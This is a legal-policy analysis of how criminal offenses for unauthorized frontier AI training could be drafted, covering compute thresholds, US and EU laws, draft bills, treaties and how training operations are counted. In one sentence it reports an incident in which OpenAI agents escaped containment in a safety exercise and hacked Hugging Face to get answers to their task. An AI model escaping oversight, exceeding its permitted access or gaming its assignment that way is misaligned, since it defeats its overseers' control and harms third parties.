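# Designing Criminal Offenses for Unauthorized Frontier AI Training and Compute Use

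## What is an unauthorized AI training run, and is it a crime today?

An unauthorized AI training run is one that the law forbids, either outright or without prior permission. Several draft treaties and bills would make such runs a crime, along with some ways of assisting them. As of December 2026, no such crime appears to be in force anywhere. A few civil and administrative laws in the European Union and three US states set duties for the largest models and let officials fine companies that neglect them.

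### Training runs, chips and clusters

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish. During training, the developer's software compares the model's prediction of the next word in a piece of text with the actual word, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. A training run is the whole process, including later rounds in which the developer trains the same model further, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. The run produces a file of weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

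The computation in a training run consists of basic arithmetic steps called operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). "Compute" refers to both this work and the hardware that does it. Lawmakers have measured a run's size by its total number of operations. The figure 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, recurs in US law.

A training run of 10^26 operations would take one AI chip about 7,900 years, assuming the chip can do 10^15 operations a second at its peak and manages 40 percent of that in practice. Developers therefore link many chips into a cluster, and 30,000 of them would finish in a little over three months. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost nearly $140 million, though newer, faster chips bring the cost down. The New York legislature used a similar sum in its 2025 AI bill. *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), from the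 law firm Hunton, summarizes a version of the bill whose main definition of a frontier model required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs.

Few organizations have the money, chips, buildings and electricity for a frontier training run. This is a large part of why people think the state could control training. A frontier run occupies a large industrial site for weeks or months, whereas a thief can copy the finished weights onto a few drives.

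People who want such control mostly argue that AI could cause a catastrophe. The California legislature's findings, reproduced in the law database AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI, citing the risk that AI will escape human control, according to OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). Sanders could point to a recent incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI models that act on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The incident is good evidence that developers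 can lose control of a model in testing, but weaker evidence for policing training, since the agents were already working on a task. Using it to justify policing training also requires the premise that training is the last stage at which the state can reliably step in.

Opponents doubt that model size is the right thing to regulate. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader frontier AI bill in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it applied strict standards by model size without enough regard for whether anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), prefers to start with mandatory transparency, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. If Bailey is right about the pace, the problem is most serious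 for a criminal limit, because a mistake in it can send someone to prison.

### Three meanings of "unauthorized"

If a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the kind of law in force determines whether the run is unauthorized.

Under a licensing law, the crime is carrying out the run without a license, so a valid license is a complete answer to the charge.

Under a cap, no company can get permission to exceed the limit. If the cap is 10^26 operations, a run that uses more is illegal no matter who the company is or how careful its staff are. The argument in court will be about how many operations the run used and which ones count.

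Under a ban or a pause, a training run is unlawful because of when it happens or what it aims to build. The Sanders–Casar bill, S. 5493, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on advanced AI until regulations exist. A prosecutor would have to show that the run fell within the forbidden class while the pause was in effect. That could be easy if the class covers every run above a set size, or very hard if it depends on what the model might be able to do.

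A legislature can combine them, for instance by licensing runs up to a cap and forbidding everything above it.

### What makes an offense criminal

Lawyers divide a crime into elements, each of which the prosecution must prove. An invented offense might read, "No person shall knowingly train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations without a license." The *conduct* is training a model. The *circumstances* are the facts that make that conduct criminal, here the number of operations and the lack of a license. Some crimes also require a *result*, such as a death in murder. This offense doesn't, so it is complete once the run passes the limit, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

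The last element is the *mental element*, or mens rea, which is what the accused must have known, intended or disregarded. Suppose an engineer starts the run after her manager falsely tells her that the license has been granted. She has done the forbidden act in the forbidden circumstances. If the offense requires her to have known that there was no license, she is innocent. If it requires recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, her guilt depends on whether she saw warning signs and went ahead anyway. If the offense imposes strict liability on whether there was a license, her belief does not matter.

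A state can also forbid the same act without making it a crime, and enforce the ban with civil penalties or administrative fines. For a civil penalty, a government lawyer sues and a court orders payment. For an administrative fine, an agency makes the finding itself, and the company can usually challenge it in court afterwards. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while an American civil court normally requires only that the claim be more likely true than not. A conviction also carries more stigma, because it is a public condemnation that counts against a person in later applications for jobs, visas and licenses. Only a criminal court can send someone to prison as punishment.

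The gap between criminal and non-criminal penalties is narrower for a company, which cannot be imprisoned, than for its engineers and executives. A state's own label also does not always settle whether an offense is criminal. Since *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights has also considered the nature of the offense and the severity of the penalty, and it gives the accused the protections of a criminal trial if these show that the charge is criminal in substance. A mental element, such as intent or negligence, does not by itself make an offense a crime, since the EU's fines for AI developers require one but are not criminal penalties.

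### The law as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold of the main laws, at 10^25 operations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Tech Jack Solutions, citing data from the research group Epoch AI, puts current frontier models above it. Exceeding the threshold is lawful but brings extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks. The Act's scope clause, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers who place general-purpose models on the EU market, so a developer who trains a huge model and keeps it in-house is largely outside its scope.

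The sanction is an administrative fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore owe up to €1.2 billion. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, at ai-act-law.eu, also lists misleading the Commission in reply to a formal request for information as a ground for a fine.

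These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, along with powers to evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's July amendments postponed many of the Act's other duties but left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

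California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later rounds of training. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and allows only the state's Attorney General to sue for it.

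That penalty provision applies only to large frontier developers. A new company with billions in investment and hardly any revenue could train a model with well over 10^26 operations and fall outside it. The threshold may also change, because from January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

California passed more AI laws in September 2026, but none of them restricts who may train a model. Two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a system of independent AI auditors. Xinhua reports that from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits these two laws cover. Newsom also ordered state agencies that month to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), but such regulations can't create a crime unless a statute authorizes it.

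New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with a promise of changes, and signed those changes on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes brought the act close to California's, and both use a threshold of 10^26 operations and the same revenue test for large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the changes also cut the maximum civil penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The lower figures appear in Public.Law's copy of the code, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

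New York has one provision that comes close to a license requirement. Under section 1428, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a registration duty rather than a license, because the statement covers little more than the company's identity, addresses, owners and contact persons, and nothing in the section lets the office refuse it. A developer who ignores the duty faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which the office can levy after a hearing, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. Daily penalties for a full year would total $365,000, well under 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. The state seems to intend to enforce the act, since registration is open and the Attorney General announced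 a dedicated AI unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Its thresholds are close to those of the other two, and its main addition is a mandatory independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its penalties and its starting date, January 1, 2027, match New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*).

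A large developer can therefore train a model of any size without breaking any of these laws, as long as it publishes its framework, follows it, files its forms and reports its incidents. None of the laws requires government approval for training or sets a prison term for training without it. No statute elsewhere seems to make unlicensed training a crime in itself either, though this is hard to prove and a security decree somewhere may be an exception. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, compares the maximum of 20 years in prison proposed in S. 5493 to penalties in nuclear weapons law, which suggests that the bill's sponsors had no closer precedent.

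A person can commit an ordinary crime to get the compute to train a model, such as breaking into someone else's cluster, defrauding investors, or smuggling chips in breach of export controls. Those offenses punish how the person got the compute, and would apply equally if the chips were used for weather forecasting.

### Four kinds of conduct a statute could punish

A legislature that wanted to go further would have four kinds of conduct to choose from.

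The most obvious offense is *training over the limit*, which means carrying out a run that lacks a license, exceeds a cap or falls within a ban. The drafter has to decide who counts as doing the training, since a large run involves executives who approve it, engineers who start it and perhaps hundreds of staff who contribute code or data.

*Supplying a barred project* means providing resources to a training effort, or to the person behind it, when the law forbids others to supply them. The supplier might sell chips, rent out a cluster or provide a building with enough electricity. Suppliers are few and easy to find, so they are attractive targets for enforcement, but they often know little about what their customers compute.

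*Concealing a run* covers lying to a regulator about its size, hiding a cluster, or falsifying logs of how many operations the run performed. Existing AI laws come closest to covering this conduct, since California, New York and the EU already impose penalties for some false or misleading statements, though only monetary ones.

*Preparing a run* is the earliest of the four. A group might stockpile chips, recruit staff and draw up a training plan for a run it knows to be unlawful, and the police might arrive before training starts. California's civil law already applies before a model is finished, because a person becomes a "frontier developer" on starting a run with the intention of using enough compute, long before the total passes 10^26 operations. A preparatory offense would apply even earlier, when the only evidence of a crime may be a warehouse of lawful hardware and its owners' intentions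 for it.

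## Which draft treaties and bills attach criminal penalties, and to what conduct?

Four recent bills on advanced AI, three in the US Congress and one in the British Parliament, include prison sentences. S. 5493 and the British bill would punish people for building a forbidden model. A 2024 bill from Senator Mitt Romney would have punished releasing a model after the government had prohibited its release, and a 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would punish certain dealings with China. S. 5493 is the only one of the four that would stop a training run because of its size. The draft treaties would do that too, but they would bind states, which would each have to pass their own criminal laws.

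### S. 5493 in two versions

On September 3, 2026, twenty days before introducing their bill, Sanders and Casar published a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that differs from the version they introduced. The ban in the summary covers only developing and deploying superintelligence. The pause covers "advanced AI", which the summary does not define by a number of operations. The 20-year maximum applies to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause. The summary specifies no mental element, but an attempt in American law normally requires intent to commit the crime, so this wording suggests that the penalty is meant for people who set out to break the law.

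The bill introduced on September 23 forbids more. Del Schlangen, who criticized it in Reason in November, reports that it bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, which could lead to superintelligence. Deployment within a company counts. Schlangen also reports that the criminal penalties cover both reckless and intentional violations.

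The extra verbs extend liability to more people. Funding covers investors, who may never see the model. Possession covers anyone who holds the weights, including a company that trained its model lawfully before the act. Schlangen points out that the sponsors describe today's models as having some of the listed traits. If so, the leading AI companies would be breaking the law as soon as the ban took effect, unless the law gave them time to delete the weights or remove the trait. The September 3 summary suggests such a grace period, since the new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which makes sense only if a company may lawfully keep the model during that work.

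Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The rules would require developers to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

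S. 5493 would therefore ban advanced AI at first and later allow it under license, while superintelligence would stay illegal throughout. A defendant could dispute the date of the switch by arguing that the department was already fully staffed when the run began, and a jury is badly placed to decide that. Congress could avoid the problem by having the department announce the end of the pause in a public notice.

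It is less clear which violations carry the full 20 years. The Associated Press report in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) says the maximum applies "in some cases", so a breach of the pause may carry less than a breach of the permanent ban. The report also describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it is not enacted before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

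Casar is already discussing a narrower bill that would ban recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and builds better AI. He posted "Ban RSI" in early November, and in an interview released on November 11 he called a "skinny bill" on the subject a priority for the new Congress and thought it might win Republican votes. No text seems to be public yet. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493, but Reason notes that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. Britain offers more material for drafting the skinny bill.

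### The British bill

ControlAI, a campaign group that warns superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning one without government backing. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that politicians often propose them to draw attention to an issue, and gives September 8 as the planned date. ControlAI had a full draft by May, so the text before Parliament may differ in places from the wording described here.

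The main offense in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is intentionally doing things designed to develop superintelligence or "facilitate" its development, or doing things with reckless disregard for the risk of that happening. Intentionally deploying or operating a superintelligent system is also a crime. The maximum sentence for each is life in prison. No amount of compute would be illegal, but ministers would monitor it by making large suppliers keep a register of their customers.

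The draft uses "facilitate" broadly, to include work designed to materially improve a "precursor skill," such as breaking into computer systems without meaningful human direction. A security company that trained a model to find holes in its clients' networks could therefore commit the intentional form of the main offense, even if it had no interest in superintelligence. The draft expressly excludes intended benefits as a defense to that form of the crime.

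The reckless form is also close to negligence, because it does not require the accused to have noticed the risk. Under ControlAI's draft, someone who "failed to give due consideration" to the risk is reckless if a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have acted differently.

Two rules of evidence make the prosecution's case even easier. If a lab trained a general coding model and found that it had become much better at hacking, the court would presume from this improvement that there was a substantial risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence. If the lab had also skipped a precaution required by regulation, such as filtering hacking manuals out of the training data, and this contributed to the risk, the omission would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. The lab could therefore face the most serious charge in the bill over a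 result it neither wanted nor expected.

The section on automated AI research comes closest to a finished ban on recursive self-improvement. It would make it a crime, again with a maximum sentence of life, to pursue the goal of having AI systems do a substantial part of AI research "with material autonomy". A system has this autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the research, and no human has specified or approved them before each material stage. A company could therefore comply by having an employee approve every stage in advance, and the draft sets no standard for how careful that review must be. ControlAI wrote in the section on precursor skills that "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count, but it did not repeat this rule for automated research, where perfunctory approval is the obvious way around the ban.

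Concealing information from the authorities, obstructing an inspector, or ignoring a government order to suspend work is a lesser offense, punishable by up to two years in prison. For the main crimes, a company can be fined up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If the offense continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover.

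Employees are particularly exposed under the section on individual liability. It treats anyone who is partly responsible for another person's offense, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, as having committed it. Since "person" includes companies, this could cover an engineer who wrote one component of a training run. To defend herself, the engineer must show that she did not intend to take part in anything that might amount to an offense, could not reasonably have known she was doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. If she were convicted, the judge would consider her role and level of control at sentencing.

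The draft also attaches a fine to the wrong subsection. Section 13(9) makes it an offense to ignore the required precautions, but the fine is for "an offence under section 13(7)", which covers the minister's duty to review a risk assessment. Read literally, the draft sets no penalty for the offense. British courts can correct an obvious drafting mistake, but they are more reluctant to do so when the correction would punish someone.

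### Older bills in Congress

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have made it a crime to knowingly deploy a model after the federal government had prohibited its release, with a penalty of up to 10 years in prison. Mitt Romney and four other senators from both parties introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, and it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended. Apart from some safety and security standards, it did not regulate training. A company that wanted to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to test it and notify a new office in the Department of Commerce. The office could then review the model and prohibit its release if the risks from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber misuse were not sufficiently mitigated. The maximum penalty for any other violation was a civil fine of $1 million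 a day.

This makes the crime one of disobeying an order. The jury would not need to judge whether the model was dangerous, because an agency would already have decided that, notified the company and explained its reasons. The company could have asked for a second review and then appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. Few defendants could plausibly claim that they did not know what was prohibited. But the penalty applies only once the model is deployed, which the bill defines as giving access to people outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and use it in-house for years without risking prison. Someone who fears that a model might escape during training or internal use would want the penalty to apply earlier.

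The bill's definitions also left a gap. The bill covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", yet the office was supposed to review models before release, when the public could not yet use them. A defense lawyer would have argued that the office had no power over an unreleased model and that its order was void.

Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act (S. 321), introduced in January 2025, would ban trade in AI technology and joint research between the United States and China, regardless of the size of a training run. For willful violations, it adopts the penalties in export-control law, which go up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. This approach to penalties is more useful here than the ban itself, because a legislature that adopts an existing penalty section also gets the court decisions interpreting "willfully", which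 would take decades to build up around a new offense.

In September 2025 Hawley introduced another bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which has no prison term. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with it. The threshold is again 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, and the bill has gone no further than the Senate Commerce Committee. The fine is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, so a year of violations would cost at least $365 million. California's SB 53, by comparison, has a maximum of $1 million per violation. The fine in S. 2938 could deter a large company more than many criminal fines would, but a well-funded company might decide to pay it, and individuals risk nothing under the bill except as shareholders.

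### Draft treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably wipe out humanity. Its Technical Governance Team has written the most detailed treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better AI algorithms, because they let developers build more capable AI with the same number of operations.

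These limits are far lower than those in the American bills. The ban would start at a tenth of the figure for the S. 5493 pause and a hundredth of the figure in Romney's bill. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so training it again would be illegal. They defend the low figure by arguing that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, used the same number for a milder purpose in a model bill published in April 2024. The bill initially classed a system as "medium-concern" if its final training run used at least 10^24 operations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reviewed the bill section by section in *RTFB* and thought even that threshold was too low.

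The approval requirement would also cover people who are not usually considered frontier developers. Sixteen H100s, the most that a person could own without monitoring, can do about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second at 40 percent of their peak. They would pass the approval threshold of 10^22 operations after 18 days, at a rental cost of about $14,000, so a university group could cross it by accident. The same chips would need about five years to reach 10^24, which makes the outright ban much harder to break unknowingly. If states criminalized violations of both rules, it would be sensible to reserve prison for runs above 10^24 and to punish a missed approval for a small run with fines, at least for a first offense.

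Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed an earlier draft treaty in 2023. Its main provision is a global compute cap, set at a number of operations that the states would agree on. Miotti went on to lead ControlAI, whose British bill has no cap. A cap is easier to check than an offense based on what someone is trying to build, but such an offense can cover a dangerous project that stays below a cap.

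The table compares the texts. For the treaties, the mental element and the penalty depend on national law, because only a state can prosecute a developer.

| Text | Forbidden conduct | Trigger | Mental element | Maximum for an individual | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5493 (US) | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system; work on advanced AI during the pause | Superintelligence or a precursor trait; 10^25 operations for the pause | Intent or recklessness | 20 years, in some cases | Introduced September 2026 |
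| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Developing, facilitating, deploying or operating superintelligence; automating AI research | What the person is building or risks building; no compute limit | Intent, or recklessness for developing and facilitating | Life | Private member's bill, September 2026 |
| Romney's bill (US) | Deploying a model after a government prohibition | An official order on a model above 10^26 operations | Knowledge | 10 years | Lapsed January 2025 |
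| S. 321 (US) | Trade in AI technology and joint research with China | A link to China; no compute limit | Willfulness | 20 years, from export-control law | Introduced January 2025 |
| S. 2938 (US) | Deploying without complying with a testing program | 10^26 operations | Silent | No prison; fine of at least $1 million a day | In committee |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Training above the ban; training without approval; holding unmonitored chips; restricted research | 10^24 operations; 10^22 operations; 16 H100s | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Proposal, 2025 |
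| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Developing systems above a cap | An agreed number of operations | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Proposal, 2023 |

### How a treaty becomes a crime

A treaty alone does not create a crime in the United States or Britain. Since *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812), federal courts have recognized only those crimes that Congress has put into a statute, and British courts need an act of Parliament before they can convict someone for what a treaty forbids. If the two governments agreed to ban training above 10^24 operations but passed no domestic law, a private company that exceeded the limit would commit no offense. Treaty drafters therefore oblige each state to legislate, some much more explicitly than others.

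Article IV of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention requires each state to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the forbidden activities on its territory, but it does not mention criminal law. The treaty took effect in 1975, and the United States did not pass a criminal statute on biological weapons until 1990.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is more demanding. Article VII requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state itself to do, and to enact criminal laws to enforce this. Each state must extend these laws to its citizens anywhere in the world. It must also give other states legal assistance, set up a national authority as a point of contact, and report the laws it has passed to the treaty's organization.

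Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention does not set a sentence or define a mental element. Britain's 1996 statute allows up to life in prison and the American one allows any term of years, but the treaty lets other states choose much lighter sentences. Many states were also slow to pass any law, and in 2003, six years after the convention took effect, its members adopted an action plan to get the rest to legislate. A developer looking for a permissive country to train in could exploit similar delays under an AI treaty.

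The American statute also shows the danger of copying a treaty too closely. Congress copied the convention's definition of a chemical weapon almost word for word, and it covers nearly any toxic chemical used for a purpose that is not peaceful. Federal prosecutors then used the statute against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the door, car and mailbox of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant to cover such a case, and threw out the convictions. The broad definition had done no harm in the treaty because governments would not bring disputes over such minor conduct. The numerical limits on operations in MIRI's draft could go into a criminal statute fairly safely, because states and engineers would interpret them the same way. A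 ban on research that advances toward superintelligence would need much more careful drafting, or a prosecutor would eventually use it against someone like a graduate student.

The United Nations Security Council can impose a similar duty without a treaty. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it required every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, and people who assist or finance the activity. The resolution binds all UN members because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. Its list of forbidden roles is more complete than Article VII's, but the resolution is weaker on punishment. The phrase "effective laws" leaves the choice of penalty open, and the paragraph on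 export controls explicitly allows either criminal or civil penalties.

A resolution of this kind on AI training would be quicker than a treaty, but any of the Council's five permanent members could veto it. An American veto would be likely now, since President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported.

An AI treaty could take the express duty to pass criminal laws from Article VII, and the list of attempts, assistance and financing from Resolution 1540. The rule on citizens abroad may matter more for AI than it did for chemical weapons, because an engineer can start a training run on another continent from a laptop. ControlAI's bill covers a run on foreign chips if a substantial part of the technical or organizational work happens in the United Kingdom, but it exempts activities carried out wholly abroad, so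 a British engineer could move overseas and do the same work legally. The bill would also require ministers to seek a worldwide agreement. The terms it lists for that agreement include "enforcement arrangements" but no duty on other states to make anything a crime.

An AI treaty would also need a way to update national crimes when its compute limits change, which Article VII does not supply. Scher and colleagues expect states to adjust the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, because better algorithms make a run of any given size more dangerous over time. If the coalition cut the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 operations, a national statute that kept the old figure would still allow runs that the treaty now forbade. A statute that pointed to the coalition's latest figure would let a foreign body immediately change American criminal law. Drug law offers a possible model, because when a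 UN commission places a new substance under international control, the US Attorney General can issue a domestic order adding it to the list of controlled drugs, and people become liable only once that order is in force. A regulator could update the compute limit in the same way, provided that it gave developers with runs already under way enough time to stop.

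## Can a count of computing operations give fair notice of a crime?

Two honest engineers can count the operations in the same training run and end up on opposite sides of a 10^26 limit, because they disagree about which operations count. The American laws that use this number only partly specify which ones do. This ambiguity matters little while the penalty is a civil fine for a missing document, but it would matter much more if exceeding the limit were a crime, because courts can strike down a criminal law that is too unclear.

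### What the courts require

In the United States, a vague criminal law violates the constitutional guarantee of due process. The Supreme Court gave two main reasons for this rule in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), which upheld a ban on disruptive noise next to schools during class. People need a reasonable chance to know what the law forbids so they can avoid it, and police, prosecutors and juries need standards so they don't make up the law case by case.

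The Court later described the limit on arbitrary enforcement as the more important aim. California required people who loitered or wandered the streets to show the police "credible and reliable" identification on request. Officers detained or arrested Edward Lawson under this law about 15 times in two years. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court struck it down because it left each officer to decide what identification was good enough. A compute limit would have the same weakness if a prosecutor could pick the counting method after learning whose model it was, and some of the few companies that train at this scale have friends or enemies in government.

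*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a federal law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for violent felonies, which it defined to include any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime, estimate its risk, and decide whether that risk was serious enough. The Court held that these uncertainties together made the clause void, even if it clearly covered a few crimes.

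Under *United States v. Williams* (2008), a law is vague if nobody can tell which fact the prosecution has to prove, but not merely because that fact is hard to prove. A compute threshold would therefore be vague if nobody could tell whether discarded work counts toward it. Missing logs would make it harder for the prosecutor to prove how many operations a run used, but they would not make the law vague.

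Courts tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate business. Hoffman Estates, a village in Illinois, required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs, and a shop that sold pipes and rolling papers sued before the village had enforced the rule against it. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld the ordinance. It expected companies to read the law before acting and, if necessary, to ask the authorities what it means. It also said that a knowledge requirement can make up for some vagueness, since the law then spares people who did not know they were doing what it prohibits. An engineer who knows that her run exceeds 10^26 operations by every counting method has had fair notice. The knowledge requirement helps less if she knows every fact about the run and the only question is whether the law counts the part she discarded.

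Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to convict people of something that was not a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights also reads it as requiring that people be able to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what will make them liable. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager argued that French law defined medicines too loosely for him to know that he couldn't sell products such as vitamin C. He lost, partly because the court expected people in business to take special care over legal risks, and partly because French courts had already ruled on similar products. A new AI crime would have no earlier rulings to clarify a loose definition.

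### How to count a training run

In a dense model, every parameter (another word for a weight) takes part in processing every token, which is a word or part of a word. Training such a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of them come from the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction with one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The other four come from the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a rule of thumb:

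operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameter count by the token count and then by 6 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10^26 operations and exceed both.

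Someone who doesn't know the size of the model can start from the hardware instead:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Epoch AI prefers to count from the model's design when it has the details, because the hardware method usually requires an assumption about utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The outcome of a case can depend on that assumption. If 30,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second run for 116 days, they perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilization, but 9.9 × 10^25 at 33 percent, just under the limit.

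The European Commission (2025) accepts both methods in the annex to its guidelines for general-purpose models, the most detailed official guidance on counting. In one worked example, the Commission calculates that a language model with 1 billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train, based on 370,000 chip-hours and the assumption that the chips ran at half their peak speed. The rule of thumb would give the same answer only if the model had trained on more than 100 trillion tokens, about three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. The chips probably ran much slower than the Commission assumed, or spent much of their time on work that the rule of thumb leaves out.

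A prosecutor with complete logs would not have to assume a utilization rate. But regulators currently depend on figures developers report, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the regimes it reviews has an independent technical way to check them.

### Where the count becomes disputable

Suppose that 12 trillion tokens into the trillion-parameter run, the engineers see that the model has stopped improving, so they return to a copy saved at 8 trillion and continue with different settings. By the end, the chips have processed 20 trillion tokens, but the work on 4 trillion of them did not affect the final weights. If the law counts every operation, the total is 1.2 × 10^26. If it counts only the operations that shaped the finished model, the total is 6 × 10^12 × 16 × 10^12, or 9.6 × 10^25, which is below the criminal threshold.

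Suppose the company had also used a trillion-parameter model to generate 5 trillion tokens of synthetic data (text that one AI model produces for another to train on). Generating a token takes only a forward pass, so this required about 10^25 operations. Adding them to the lower figure gives 1.06 × 10^26, which makes the run illegal again.

The Commission would count the compute used to generate the synthetic data unless the data was publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The Commission would probably exclude the abandoned 4 trillion tokens, because it leaves out compute that improves a model only through lessons learned by humans. Its rules would therefore put this run over a 10^26 limit.

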